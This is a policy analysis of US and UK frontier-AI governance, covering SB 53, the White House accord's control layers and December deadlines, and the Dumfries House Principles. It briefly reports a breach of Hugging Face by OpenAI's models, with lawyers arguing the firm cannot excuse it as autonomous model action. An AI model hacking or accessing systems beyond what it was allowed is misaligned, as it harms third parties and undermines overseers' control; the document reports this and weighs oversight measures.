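The California and New York laws are both weaker than bills their legislatures had already passed. California's SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, the California law, contains neither requirement. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying also weakened SB 53, and compares it with the stricter bill then awaiting a decision in New York. The New York bill also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, until the governor's changes removed the ban.

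Legislators in both states thus ended up requiring roughly what the leading companies already did. This fits the idea that voluntary practice can limit how far a law goes, because a company can hardly object to a duty it already meets, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. But lobbying explains the deletions more directly. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people use them. That objection concerns the bill's design and doesn't suggest that he thought pledges had solved the problem.

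### What has changed since the laws took effect

A company that breaks its own framework can now face a fine in California, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The frameworks' discretionary wording also makes violations harder to prove. If a framework says that the company "may consider" pausing, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the company had not considered it.

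An early dispute over this kind of ambiguity began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed Anthropic's missing White House commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had released a coding model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had not applied the safeguards its framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that it only needed those safeguards if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group's accusation was not itself enforcement, but under SB 53 the state could ask a court to settle the dispute. If the framework had been purely voluntary, only OpenAI's reputation would have been at stake.

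The state was still working out basic questions that autumn, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. The report's summary doesn't mention any fines. Ziosi and co-authors see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy: companies disclose how they manage risks, and government bodies check what they disclose. They credit the law with inspiring similar rules in New York and Illinois, and call it a "critical first step". Several contributors have a stake in the subject. One writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California agency that receives the incident reports.

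SB 53 has also come up in a class action that two groups of lawyers filed under California's computer crime law after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse the breach by saying that a model acted autonomously. If a court accepted this argument, SB 53 would have some force in private lawsuits, which its drafters may not have planned, since only the attorney general can seek its fines.

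In Europe, the duties have applied to companies since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. That leaves only four months to open a case, investigate and impose a penalty by December 2026, so we could learn little from the absence of a fine by then.

Because SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, it gives companies a reason to promise less. The largest platforms cut their promises before audits began under the EU disinformation code. There is no good evidence yet that SB 53 has had the same effect. Between February and April 2025, before SB 53 contained any provisions on frameworks, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI made their promises depend on what competitors did. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy about eight weeks after the law took effect, but it had already published a separate document on how it would comply, and it described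 the policy as voluntary. Anthropic can therefore weaken the better-known policy without necessarily changing what the state can enforce.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Some reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, but this is the same signatory. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and Elon Musk, who runs the combined company, signed the document. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign this one.

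The text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they behave, during both training and deployment, and that ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
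3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the standards as voluntary, and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce them. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force the government set up to oversee the accord, has no authority from Congress, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Companies may still hesitate to anger an administration that ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model in June. If they keep the accord for that reason, they will be responding to the government's other powers.

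The accord requires a company to have an outside evaluator, while California's SB 53 only requires it to describe how it uses outside evaluators. The accord's phrase about hacking is unusually concrete. Another incident like the Hugging Face breach would be strong evidence that a company's controls had failed, regardless of its documentation.

The outside auditor assesses only whether the company's controls work as intended, and the company decides what they are intended to do. Auditors had a similar job in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, and adding them made no detectable difference to emissions or accidents. The accord also has no rule for what happens if an auditor finds that the controls do not work.

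### What the December deadlines require

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on some, and the White House published them that evening on X, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company has five things to do:

| Deadline | Commitment | What would probably count as compliance | What remains undefined |
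|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team exists | Its size and powers, and whether an existing team is enough |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract | What the auditor can see, when the work must finish and whether anyone will publish it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A public document with dates | Which controls it must cover, and in how much detail |
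| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Standards that the company has adopted | Who decides what the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance | A genuine attempt to arrange the meeting | What makes the committee independent, and what it must do about a failure |

LaCasse calls these dates "binding deadlines", but a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding". "Nonbinding" is more accurate. The companies have agreed to fixed dates, but Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary, and LaCasse also writes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

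The deadlines make it easier to check whether companies follow through, much as the Paris summit date did for the Seoul frameworks. But only the roadmap clearly has to be public. A company could hire an auditor, adopt standards and convene its board, and outsiders might learn only that it had done so.

Meeting the deadlines would also be weak evidence that the accord changed anything, because some of the companies were already meeting some of its terms. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety since 2024, and Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company. A fairer test would be to record what each of the six companies had in place on 2 December and count only what they added after that. The best evidence will come from companies that had no outside auditor and no plans to hire one.

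The commitment to form an internal safety team will be the hardest to judge from outside. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. Duball writes that, according to company emails described in the report, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Staff saw the problem but lacked the power to make OpenAI fix it. The September text included a promise to "empower" a safety team, but the deadline applies only to forming one.

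### The case for and against the accord

Supporters present the accord as a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that developers were "moving together as one". If they are, that matters because companies in a close race are more likely to accept a burdensome safeguard if their rivals do too. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions remain unanswered.

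Critics doubt that promises without penalties can outweigh competition. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the only way to reduce the harms to the public is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology discussed outside testing in general. She supports it, but told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed were measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix the problems and a clear division of responsibilities. The published commitments partly cover the last two. They require an internal team to make sure that the company fixes problems, but nobody outside the company can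 force it to do so.

Bogen's criticism is the more useful of the two because the signatories could address it without a new law. For example, they could let auditors publish a short verdict, or agree not to release a model until they have fixed the problems the auditor found. Otherwise, boards may learn a good deal from the audits, but little of it may reach anyone else.

### The Dumfries House Principles

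A day after the White House set its deadlines, the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, published ten principles for AI. The foundation had developed the text in confidential talks since King Charles III's meeting in Scotland. The principles contain no deadlines, and no one is assigned to check whether companies follow them.

It isn't clear that any company signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse refers to "signatories", citing the BBC. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), which should be the most reliable source, lists none. It says contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The King's Foundation, at whose headquarters the meeting took place, similarly thanks those who attended and contributed (D'Cruz, *The Dumfries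 House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, 2026). On this evidence, companies took part and some publicly welcomed the result, but the organisers don't say that any company made a promise.

The principles would be hard to break in any case. According to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), they hold that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and that caution at the frontier is common sense. They also call for fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, more fulfilling work and wider access to education. Almost any developer could say it already agrees with them, and could claim to be cautious whether it delayed a model for six months or released it tomorrow.

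Their supporters do not present them as rules. The foundation says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values and limits against which people can judge their choices. Its director, James Arroyo, calls them "the beginning not the end of the AI story". George Osborne, speaking for OpenAI, welcomed them and said safety should set the pace of progress. Shared language could be useful if staff quote it when arguing with managers, or if governments later turn parts of it into law. King Charles said the talks had included "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", so participants may also have learned something about one another's limits.

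The main objection is that nobody can tell whether the principles are working. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, also welcomed them but said engineers now have to turn them into practice. That would mean making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and testing and monitoring systems as they change. These details would let an outsider check a company's conduct, and the White House accord at least begins to supply a few of them. Another reason for doubt is the experiment in which the software engineers' code of ethics made no measurable difference to people's choices.

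### Has the accord taken the place of a federal law?

Several federal proposals were under discussion when the companies signed the accord. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In mid-September senators were negotiating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The same day, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

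Two weeks later the White House had a voluntary agreement and Congress had not passed a law. The agreement may not have displaced legislation, because the administration already preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June had invited companies to show the government their models up to 30 days before release but gave it no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and that Congress remained at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus among legislators was "elusive". He did not say that the agreement made a law unnecessary.

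Probably none of these bills therefore had a good chance of passing in September. With the president opposed, supporters would have needed either to change his mind or to win two-thirds majorities in both chambers. The accord could still have slowed the Senate talks or made it easier for Trump to refuse. Nobody has yet produced evidence of either effect, such as a senator who withdrew support and cited the accord.

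The signatories' later conduct is also evidence against the idea that companies sign pledges simply to avoid laws. In October Anthropic confirmed that it had drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a model's release if it posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). By early December both Anthropic and OpenAI had published further proposals for regulation, and Bill Gates had asked Congress for a separate AI regulator.

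Supporting a law in general commits a company to little, though, and companies can also use their support to influence what the law contains. Neely warns that companies tend to propose standards they can meet, and the full text of Anthropic's draft was still unpublished in late October. The draft's thresholds come from SB 53, a state disclosure law that defines a catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If Congress adopted Anthropic's version, that definition would be used to decide whether to stop a release, which would go far beyond anything the companies have promised in the accord.

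A longer-lasting substitute for law may come from the task force. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that its chair, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing a standards body before the accord, prompted by a July essay in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority can fine or expel American stockbrokers, and federal law requires most of them to belong to it. Without such a law, an AI version would be another forum that companies could leave. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force began 120 days of work in mid-October and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. That period ends around 12 February 2027,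 soon after the last of the accord's deadlines.

The new Democratic-led Congress, which meets in January, will provide a better test. Legislators could write the accord's four layers into a bill, as California did with safety frameworks. Free Press Journal notes that the accord leaves room for later legislation. Legislators could also cite a missed deadline as a reason to act. If they instead postpone a bill to see how the accord works, that would be the first direct evidence that voluntary commitments take the place of binding rules.

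A federal statute is probably the greatest threat to existing rules. The June draft in the House would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. If its final wording covered SB 53 and the RAISE Act, it would suspend the two American laws that turned voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Developers' obligations could then be stronger or weaker, depending on what Congress required instead.
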